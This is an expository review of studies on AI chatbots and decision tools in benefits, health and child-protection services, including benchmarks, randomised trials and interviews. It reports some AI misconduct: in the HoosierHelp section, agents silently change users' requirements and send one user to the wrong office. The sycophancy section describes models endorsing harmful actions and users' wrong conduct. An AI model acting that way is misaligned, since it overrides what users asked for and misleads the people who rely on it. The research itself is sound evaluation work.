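People in difficulty often give a muddled account of what they need. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents handle this when they refer people to local help. Its database holds 3,971 services in Indiana, from food pantries to tax offices, taken from the state's public directory. An agent has to find out what the user needs, where she lives, when she is free, how she wants to make contact, what documents she has and whether she belongs to a group such as veterans. It then searches the database and recommends a service.

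GPT-4.1-mini played the users in 240 conversations, 48 for each of five kinds of behaviour. Cooperative users answered clearly, and rambling ones added worries about paperwork or a buzzing phone. Contradictory users said, for example, that Thursday morning suited them but that they could not do Thursday morning. In half of the conversations, no service met the user's first request, and the agent had to ask whether she could accept another place, time or way of making contact. The percentages of conversations that ended in exactly the right referral were:

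| Model | Cooperative | Rambling | Contradictory | First request can be met | First request cannot be met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 85.4 | 60.4 | 41.7 | 82.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 18.8 | 72.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.3 | 62.5 | 10.4 | 69.2 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.3 | 58.3 | 25.0 | 69.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72.9 | 52.1 | 12.5 | 78.3 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 64.6 | 60.4 | 50.0 | 85.0 | 38.3 |
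| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.3 | 43.8 | 22.9 | 60.8 | 30.0 |

GPT-5.4 fell from 81.25% with cooperative users (39 of 48 conversations) to 18.75% with contradictory ones (9 of 48). Qwen3.7-Max fell from 85.42% to 41.67%. These drops are far too large to be due to chance, even with so few conversations.

The agent could have resolved each contradiction with one more question, because the simulated user gives the true answer as soon as the agent asks. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents rarely recognised the need to ask and searched too soon. The search tool treats every detail as a strict requirement, so a wrong day removes the right service from the results. The agents also had instructions to recommend something as soon as a search returned a match, so an early search could end the conversation before the agent discovered the mistake. Those instructions didn't mention contradictions, and adding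 a line that tells the agent to resolve them first would be easy to try.

The limit on conversation length probably explains some of the fall too. Each conversation could last up to eight turns, and GPT-5.4 averaged 7.73 with contradictory users, so at least 73% of those conversations used all eight. An agent that ran out of turns before making a recommendation scored nothing. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which took about four turns, did best with these users.

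When the agents could not meet a user's first request, they often changed the requirements without asking. In one conversation, a man wanted help with tax near his home on Friday between 12:30 and 2:30 pm. Nothing matched. He would have accepted another town, but instead of asking, the agent dropped the time, widened the search to a county he had not mentioned, and sent him to the wrong office. A real person might lose an afternoon's pay to make that trip.

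Models often referred users to the right service without correctly recording all their requirements. GPT-5.4 found the right service in 64.17% of conversations but recorded every requirement correctly in only 38.75%, the best result of any model. This can matter a great deal if the missing requirement is a document the user doesn't have.

### How well simulated users stand in for people

The simulated users in HoosierHelp are too obliging. The impatient ones complain but still answer every question, while a real impatient person can leave the conversation. GPT-5.4 did exactly as well with the impatient users as with the cooperative ones. Contradictions in real people's answers may also be harder to resolve, since someone whose shifts change every week may not know whether she is free on Thursday.

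Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative than the real people, gave more information at the start and seldom objected to mistakes, which made the agent look better than it was. The well-briefed simulated claimant in Public Benefits Bench probably had the same effect. Simulators are also difficult to check. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), four existing sets of checks all failed to detect simulated users that favoured one agent.

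Simulation can also hide the differences between groups that these tests are meant to find. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), real people used a GPT-4o agent for shopping tasks, such as returning an order. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was about 19 points, although the smaller group had only 22 people. Simulated users predicted the results of the African American Vernacular English speakers much less accurately.

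This is the strongest evidence here that who is asking affects the outcome, because real people typed the messages. But it concerns an old model and shopping, and the participants acted out tasks someone else had written.

### A test with real claimants

A better test would recruit people who claim benefits through food banks, benefits offices and community groups, because online panels tend to miss people who struggle to read or rarely use a computer. Participants would ask about their own circumstances in their own words, since a written scenario would give them the vocabulary and the relevant facts. An experienced caseworker would interview each participant to establish the right answer, and would correct any bad advice before the participant acted on it.

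Researchers could also test whether bad answers come from poor wording or missing facts. They would rewrite each person's messages in fluent English without adding information, then give both versions to the same chatbot. If the fluent version got a better answer, the system would need to handle poorly worded messages better. If both versions got bad answers, it would need to ask more questions.

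Such a test has to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who get a correct answer. If those shares are 80% and 70%, n is about 290. If they are 80% and 75%, it is about 1,090. Seshadri and colleagues recruited around 40 people for most of their groups and gave each of them four tasks.

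Tests should randomly assign some participants to the ordinary phone line or website instead of the chatbot, because people who write poor English may be better off with the chatbot even if it gives them worse answers than it gives fluent writers.

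## Experiments with people who receive the advice

A chatbot that scores well on a benchmark may still fail its users, because they may leave out a fact that decides the answer or fail to pick the right suggestion out of several. Researchers have to study people using the advice to find out how often this happens.

Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't would be misleading. Those who choose a chatbot may be younger or more confident, or have simpler problems, and might have done better anyway. *Randomisation* means letting chance decide who gets the chatbot and who gets something else. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in everything except the help they received, including in ways nobody thought to measure. The effect of the chatbot is then

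effect = share who decide correctly with the chatbot − share who decide correctly without it

The second share is the counterfactual.

### The Oxford trial of medical advice

The most informative trial so far concerns health. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults from an online panel between August and October 2024, in groups that resembled the national population. Each participant worked through up to two of ten medical scenarios as though the symptoms were their own. One scenario was about a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another was about a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted.

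Participants had to say which of five healthcare services they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions without knowing the intended answers.

Researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. The Command R+ chatbot searched the web before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS site. Each group provided 600 answers.

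The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded a little under half the time. It was also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had flagged, but it was no better at choosing a service. Across all four groups, participants chose the correct service 43.0% of the time, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

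The university's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), describes chatbots as less helpful than search engines. The trial found this for naming the condition, but it found no clear difference in the choice of service, which determines whether someone goes to hospital or stays at home. It could have missed a difference of about five percentage points in either direction.

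The control group also had good alternatives to a chatbot, such as the NHS website, which is free, well written and familiar to most people in Britain. Someone who would otherwise spend an hour on hold with a SNAP office might gain more from a chatbot than these participants did.

### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the good advice disappeared.

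| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Participant named one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

About 29 percentage points were lost before GPT-4o gave its advice, and at least 31 more between the advice and the participant's final answer.

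The first loss came partly from facts that users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out some necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour. The model suggested indigestion. The participant had not said where the pain was or how often it came, details that would probably have pointed to gallstones.

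Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, got opposite advice from GPT-4o. One described a "terrible headache", a stiff neck and pain from light, and the chatbot suggested resting in a dark room. The other reported the same symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and the chatbot told that user to get emergency help. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but the first user had left out the word "suddenly", which is important medical information. Still, a bad headache with a stiff neck is alarming enough that the chatbot should have asked how it started.

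The second loss occurred after the models had given their suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions at the end, and 38.7% of those were relevant, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

People without medical training may have little basis for deciding which advice to follow. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. The sample is very small, but the result fits the Oxford trial, where one participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

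Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. This is more true of identifying conditions than of choosing services. The models chose the wrong service more than 40% of the time even when given all the facts, so better communication alone would not have been enough.

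Neither of the standard tests, medical exam questions and simulated patients, predicted these problems. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario. The researchers then reran the trial with GPT-4o in the role of the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as real people, and did badly on different scenarios than real people did.

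Missing facts should also worsen results with official chatbots, because a SNAP claimant is no more likely than a patient to know which details matter. Choosing badly among the answers may do less harm, because a question about a benefit rule usually has one answer, whereas a headache has many possible causes. But if a reply gives a rule and three exceptions, the claimant still has to decide which one applies to her.

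### Would newer models do better?

All three models in the Oxford trial are now out of date. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had phased out the model in the study and that its current models answer health questions significantly better. According to The Star, OpenAI also said the newer models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Meta, which makes Llama, did not respond.

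The increase in follow-up questions directly addresses the first loss, but it is unknown whether it helps people make better decisions. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models and real participants.

Newer models have had mixed results when tested without users. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 medical cases to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each. The models had to choose between emergency care, other medical care and self-care. The best one, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Newer models were not better overall, though models that reason before answering had become better at recognising when someone could stay at home. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, the more recent GPT-5.5 did best of three models on questions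 about breathing problems, but all three underestimated the urgency of some cases.

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave scenarios written by clinicians to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's dedicated health product. It failed to escalate half of the emergencies, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*. It also told 64% of the patients who only needed rest to do something more, such as book an appointment, but it sent none of them to an emergency room (Healthcare Brew, 2026).

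OpenAI objected that the design did not reflect how people normally talk to ChatGPT about their health. The criticism is fair, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also attributes part of such failures to the test's format. But a realistic conversation doesn't necessarily produce a better result. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o did worse with real users than when it was given complete descriptions. A model that asks good questions might do better with users than with descriptions, but only another trial with people could show whether it does.

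### Trust, warmth and the decision to check

People who can't judge an answer themselves can still look it up. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied when people do this. They gave 199 people six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 showed its answer, with links to sources, before the participant chose. It answered three randomly chosen questions correctly and the other three incorrectly.

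Each participant was also randomly assigned either a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" All participants could search the web or consult another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

After the questions, participants rated their general trust in chatbots. Yazan and colleagues report its effect in *log-odds*. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the log-odds are

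ln[p / (1 − p)]

When the chatbot was right, trust that was one standard deviation higher went with an increase of 0.54 in the log-odds of answering correctly. When the chatbot was wrong, it went with a decrease of 0.37. For a typical participant using the neutral chatbot on a typical question, this means roughly the following:

| | Average trust | Trust one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
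| Chatbot is right | 75% answer correctly | 84% answer correctly |
| Chatbot is wrong | 15% answer correctly | 11% answer correctly |

Over all six questions, trust made no significant difference, but this chatbot was wrong half the time. If the same figures held for a chatbot that was right nine times out of ten, the more trusting users would gain about seven percentage points on average. Trusting a good chatbot is therefore sensible for most people, but it harms those whose cases the chatbot gets wrong, such as claimants covered by an exception it omits.

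The trust result is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment, because participants were not randomly assigned different levels of trust. They also rated their trust only after finishing, so noticing the chatbot's mistakes may have led some of them to give lower ratings.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (an increase of 0.72 in log-odds, p = 0.03). For a typical participant, that would raise the chance of agreeing from about 35% to 53%. Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy, perhaps because people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer often picked another wrong one. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect on agreement was significant only when the chatbot was wrong. But the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right (0.66, p = 0.057), so warmth may make people more likely to agree whether or not the chatbot is right.

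Whether participants checked was mostly a matter of habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Participants who opened more websites were no more accurate, probably because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict. Looking up a benefit rule on a government website should be more useful.

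The chatbot's links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened, though a search button directly below the chatbot gave them an easy alternative. This matters for official chatbots because GOV.UK Chat relies on users following its links to check its answers. The participants may have been more willing to check than most people, since two thirds had a degree and most of those invited had dropped out when they learned they would have to install the browser extension.

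### Chatbots that take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sided with the user. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions (such as forging a supervisor's signature), and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a quarrel. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts.

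For the advice requests and the harmful actions, another language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The measure was

endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + disapproving replies)

The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit quarrels and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. On ordinary advice, they affirmed users 48% more often than the people who had answered the same questions, which appears to mean 48 percentage points above a human rate of 39%. The widely quoted finding that AI affirms users "49% more often" than humans seems to be the average of 51%, 47% and 48%.

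The formula leaves out replies that took no clear side, so the endorsement rate is not a share of all replies. For the median model, it is based on only 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice requests.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The table gives the difference in effect between supportive and critical replies on a seven-point scale.

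| Experiment | Belief that one was right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with tone varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with stated source varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, as one would expect, since people know and care more about their own quarrels. But the effects were still clear after a single conversation. Participants also rated the supportive chatbot's answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

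No group received neutral advice, so these differences do not measure the effect of flattery alone. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives the instructions for the live chat. One chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite. Some of the gap may therefore come from people softening their views after criticism.

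Earlier concern about sycophancy centred on people at risk of delusions. Cheng and colleagues found similar effects across ages, personalities and levels of experience with AI, and concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. However, their participants came from an online panel, so the experiments provide little evidence about people in acute distress.

A benefits chatbot will rarely have to judge a quarrel, and a question about SNAP rules has a correct answer regardless of the user's feelings. The results on judgement may therefore apply only in part, for instance when a claimant argues that her brother's gift was really a loan. The results on trust are more directly relevant, because an agency that chooses its chatbot by user satisfaction could end up with the one that most often tells people what they want to hear.

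### When the answer comes from the government

Official chatbots carry a government's name, which could make people more likely to believe them. None of these experiments randomly assigned an official label. The closest is one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, in which 801 participants read identical replies but were told that the writer was either a person or an AI. They trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but a supportive reply changed their judgement just as much whether they thought a person or an AI had written it.

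Telling people that an answer comes from AI may therefore do little to protect them if the answer is bad. The same experiment gives some reason to think an official label could make matters worse. Supportive replies had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective, and people may well see a government chatbot as more objective than a commercial one. But participants were not randomly assigned to see the adviser as objective, so this link may not be causal.

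Jo and colleagues' interviews with SNAP applicants suggest that reactions to an official label would differ from person to person. SNAP had rejected all ten participants at least once. In video calls of about an hour each, they read a sample rejection letter and questioned a prototype chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and used Indiana's policy manual. They then described how they might use such a system and whether they would prefer a caseworker. The researchers grouped their comments by theme, including three kinds of trust: whether the chatbot was competent, whether it was honest and fair, and whether it was on the applicant's side.

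Trust affected how stressful participants expected applying to be. One thought people would feel less watched and freer to ask questions with a chatbot, and another liked being able to ask all day without bothering anyone. A third, who said a caseworker had lied about their earnings in the file, expected an AI to be neutral. Others disliked the chatbot's lack of feeling because they feared that nobody would listen to them. One said applying in person felt more meaningful because "they get to listen to you".

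These are expectations, since nobody used the prototype for a real application and the researchers did not measure stress during one. They also did not report how many of the prototype's answers were correct. Jo and colleagues see possible overtrust in the five people who accepted the answers unchecked, but this would be over-reliance only where the answers were wrong.

Participants disagreed about who should run the chatbot. One wanted to see a government or non-profit web address, and another said that a government website would show that the information was reputable. A third thought that some applicants would be more comfortable with a university or a local food bank than with the state or federal government. An applicant who worries about what the benefits office will do with her words may leave out a gift from her brother, and the chatbot then can't warn her about it. An official label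 could therefore make people more likely to believe the answer but less likely to reveal the facts it depends on. To test this, researchers would have to vary the label at random and record what people type as well as whether they believe the answer.

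## Trials with caseworkers and child protection workers

Agencies that use decision-support tools rely on staff to catch the software's mistakes before they reach a client. This safeguard matters more as agencies use more AI internally. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, and states use it to process benefit documents, look for fraud and help determine eligibility, according to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026).

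Staff also make many mistakes without AI. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites a federal figure that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, though that includes procedural errors. An AI tool could therefore help clients even if staff missed some of its mistakes. The best evidence on whether such tools help comes from two randomised trials, one with benefits caseworkers and one with child protection workers.

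### Caseworkers with good and bad suggestions

Gosciak and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, and each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The questions were hard because they reflected errors that auditors find in real cases. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside every question.

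The chatbot displayed answers that the researchers had collected in advance from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. SNAP experts helped them pick the most helpful correct answer to each question and, where the models had produced one, the most plausible wrong answer. The researchers could then set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100% by choosing which answers to display. The models are old, but the results should go out of date slowly because they concern how people respond to a tool of a given accuracy.

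| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49.0% |
| 53–73% correct | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% correct | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% correct | 51 | 76.3% |

Even the poor chatbots helped, because on these questions they were at least as accurate as the caseworkers. To see what a single wrong suggestion does, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions that had a wrong suggestion for at least some participants. The percentages of correct answers were:

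| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75.0 | 85.4 | 29.7 |
| Medium (11 questions) | 53.9 | 79.1 | 22.2 |
| Hard (20 questions) | 22.4 | 67.7 | 13.2 |
| All 35 | 38.0 | 72.9 | 18.5 |

Wrong suggestions from the chatbot cut caseworkers' accuracy on easy questions from 75% to about 30%. Gosciak and colleagues describe this as a fall of about two thirds, though on these figures it is closer to 60%. Most caseworkers could answer these questions on their own, but many gave up the right answer when the chatbot suggested a wrong one. There were only four easy questions, but accuracy fell by almost the same proportion on the 11 medium questions.

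The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, which is close to zero. Years of experience made little difference to their scores. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality.

### Correct suggestions that went unused

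A caseworker who follows suggestions at much the same rate, whatever their quality, will accept some bad ones and reject some good ones. Rejecting the good ones is under-reliance, and it limits how much a better chatbot can help. The caseworkers' accuracy is

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

where a is the share of suggestions that are correct, r is how often caseworkers answer correctly after a correct suggestion, and w is how often they do so after a wrong one. On the 35 questions, r was 72.9% and w was 18.5%. If those rates hold, improving the chatbot from 80% to 100% accuracy raises the caseworkers' accuracy only from 62% to 73%. They would still get more than a quarter of the questions wrong with the right answer on the screen.

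Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers began to lag behind the chatbot when it was about 80% accurate, and the gap was wide above 90%. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot answered 65% correctly on average. The gap is well established, but the exact shape of the curve is uncertain because only 17 caseworkers saw the middling chatbots, and the three-point difference between them and the top group could easily be chance.

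Gosciak and colleagues consider correct suggestions that caseworkers don't use a much larger problem than wrong ones that they follow. In terms of the number of errors, they are right. Nava's real chatbot answered 85% of the trial's questions correctly. At that accuracy, caseworkers given 100 questions like these 35 would answer about 23 wrongly despite a correct suggestion. Wrong suggestions would lead them to miss only about three that they would have got right alone.

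If a caseworker ignores a chatbot's correct suggestion, the client is usually no worse off than without the chatbot. But if the caseworker replaces a right answer with the chatbot's wrong one, the chatbot has harmed the client.

### How the average can rise while some clients lose

Suppose 1,000 clients ask easy questions. The chatbot suggests the right answer for 900 of them. It gets the other 100 wrong because it leaves out an exception, such as the one that lets disabled claimants deduct their fares to the hospital. If caseworkers behave as they did in the trial, the numbers of clients who get a correct answer are:

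| Clients | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 900 under the general rule | 675 | 769 |
| 100 under the exception | 75 | 30 |
| All 1,000 | 750 | 799 |

Average accuracy rises from 75% to about 80%, but the number of correct answers for clients under the exception falls by more than half. An agency that tracked only the average would miss this decline.

Withdrawing the chatbot would also have a drawback, since a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would raise caseworkers' accuracy on hard questions from 22% to about 62%. An agency would do better to find out which clients the chatbot gives wrong answers about and have caseworkers check the policy manual in those cases.

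### From the test to the office

The trial's results probably overstate how much a chatbot would improve accuracy in an ordinary office. The researchers asked participants not to use Google or other tools, but a caseworker at her desk can look up a rule or ask a colleague. Her accuracy without the chatbot is therefore likely to be higher than 49%. If she has time to check the chatbot's suggestions, she might also catch more of the wrong ones.

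Multiple choice made the task easier for Nava's chatbot as well. It scored 85% with answer options and 76% without them on 89 questions asked in both formats. Participants did not have to type a question or decide which facts to include, but their median time per question was still about the same, at 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without.

About 37% of participants failed an attention check that told them to pick an obviously wrong option. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because caseworkers are often distracted at work too. The results for those who passed were similar.

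Nava also tried the chatbot in real offices for 14 weeks, with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of them used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and that use declined over time. The chatbot's answers required a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade, so caseworkers could not pass them on unchanged to every client.

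Caseworkers who never open the tool also under-rely on it, but often for sensible reasons. In Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), some caseworkers said they needed the chatbot only once or twice a month and forgot about it. Others already knew the answer, or wanted information about local shelters and hotlines, which the chatbot did not cover. Some feared passing on outdated rules and asked for a "last updated" date on every answer. Caseworkers used the chatbot more where managers kept encouraging its use and colleagues helped one another.

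Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* (2026) reports that the trial and the pilot together showed that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40%. The figure comes from the trial's hypothetical questions and is a relative increase, equal to about 20 percentage points on a base of 49%. The pilot's evidence that the chatbot made caseworkers' work less burdensome was inconclusive, and nobody measured whether clients received more benefits.

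### A risk score for child protection teams

The second trial, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), did measure what happened to clients, in this case children. It took place in a large county in Colorado, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review reports of possible abuse or neglect. They have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator, and do so for about 30% of reports.

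The decision-support tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20. It used *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here p is the probability that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years, the x's are facts from official records, and the b's are weights learned from about 500,000 past records. A score of 1 meant a probability below 0.5%, 15 meant 14%, and 20 meant 48%. Most of the predictive power came from the family's past contact with child protection. The model did not use race, ethnicity, disability or any information about the new allegation.

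From November 2020 to March 2022, a trial covering 4,681 children randomly varied, by household, whether the team could see the score. Grimon and Mills then used statewide hospital records to see how the children fared.

| Outcome | Change when teams could see the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index of harm | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Admissions with an injury | −21% | 0.068 |
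| Visits linked to drugs or alcohol | −44% | 0.063 |
| High-priority admissions | −13% | 0.112 |
| Assault or self-harm | −34% | 0.142 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | −12% | 0.335 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | −16% | 0.585 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. By that standard, only the combined index is statistically significant. The fall in injury admissions, the trial's best-known result, narrowly misses the threshold. It amounts to about three fewer admissions per 100 children, from a base of about 17.

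Encouragingly, all six measures moved in the right direction. But Grimon and Mills had chosen them in advance without specifying how to combine them, and a simpler count of hospital visits gave a p-value of 0.100. The number of children with the most extreme harm fell by 60% (p = 0.004), but they had not planned this comparison. The study is also part of a research programme led by two of the people behind such tools, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable.

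Still, this is unusually good evidence, because the trial involved real decisions by about 170 workers and the outcome data came from hospitals that had no part in it. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, which is cheap if the effect is real.

### How workers used the score

The total number of investigations stayed the same, and so did the rate for high-scoring children. But the teams chose different children to investigate among those with the same score.

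With the score available, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The children the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. It suggests that the teams had become better at recognising which children were safe.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a long family history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The meeting notes fit this explanation. Teams that could see the score mentioned siblings and custody more often (p = 0.059) and used more words about timing, such as "new" and "prior" (p = 0.039). The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. However, Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted workers to think harder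 about a family's past.

The training probably helped, because workers learned from examples why they should not decide on the score alone. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, even though the law requires an investigation. A child with a long history might score 20 even if the new report described nothing that legally counts as neglect.

Workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also showed they can resist a faulty score. The county introduced a similar tool in August 2016 and later discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have given. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Most of the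 wrong scores were close to the right ones, so this was a fairly mild test. But the cases were real, and nobody had told the workers to look for errors.

### Objections to scoring families

Child welfare scoring has serious critics, and most of their evidence comes from Allegheny County. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) cites an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) survey, which found that 26 US states had considered predictive tools in child welfare by 2021, and that places in at least 11 of them used the tools.

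A model trained on official records can reproduce the habits of the officials who made them. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the Allegheny tool, objects to the tool's use of jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health records, because police and public agencies have watched Black and poor families more closely. A wealthy parent who pays for private therapy may not appear in the county's data. The tool also predicts the county's own decisions to remove children from home, so if high scores lead to more investigations, and investigations to more removals, later data will seem to confirm the scores.

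Defenders reply that the alternative is human judgement, which can also be biased. In the Colorado trial, teams that could not see the score investigated Black children with below-median scores about 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. When teams could see the score, the rates were similar.

This would be a striking success if it held up, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Across all Black children, investigations fell by roughly 13 points, but the estimate is imprecise. Grimon and Mills found no sign of more harm to low-scoring Black children whom the teams left alone, but there were too few of these children to rule it out. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes is statistically significant. An earlier version of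 the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a software error.

Letting the score decide would probably be worse. Grimon and Mills calculated that if the county had investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores, it would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did on their own.

Evidence from Allegheny supports the same conclusion. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research in which workers reduced racial disparities by overruling the tool. That research compared the workers' decisions with the results of always following the tool, so it cannot show whether disparities grew after the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change.

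**Risk by household.** In the version of the Allegheny tool that the ACLU audited, workers saw one score or label for all the children in a report, based on the highest-scoring child. The ACLU imagines a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the five-year-old, but the teenager's score makes the whole household "high risk". The county then investigates unless a supervisor decides otherwise. Under this rule, 33% of Black households and 20% of other households counted as high risk.

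The ACLU acknowledges that the county already required staff to assess every child in a report before it had the tool. This explains why the county looks at siblings, but not why a worker should see one number instead of three. The Colorado screen also emphasised the highest score, but it listed each child's score as well.

The default response to a high score matters more. Colorado's teams were free to ignore the score, so their results do not justify Allegheny's rule. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring investigations of high-scoring children would have added little, because workers who could see the score were already finding most of those in danger.

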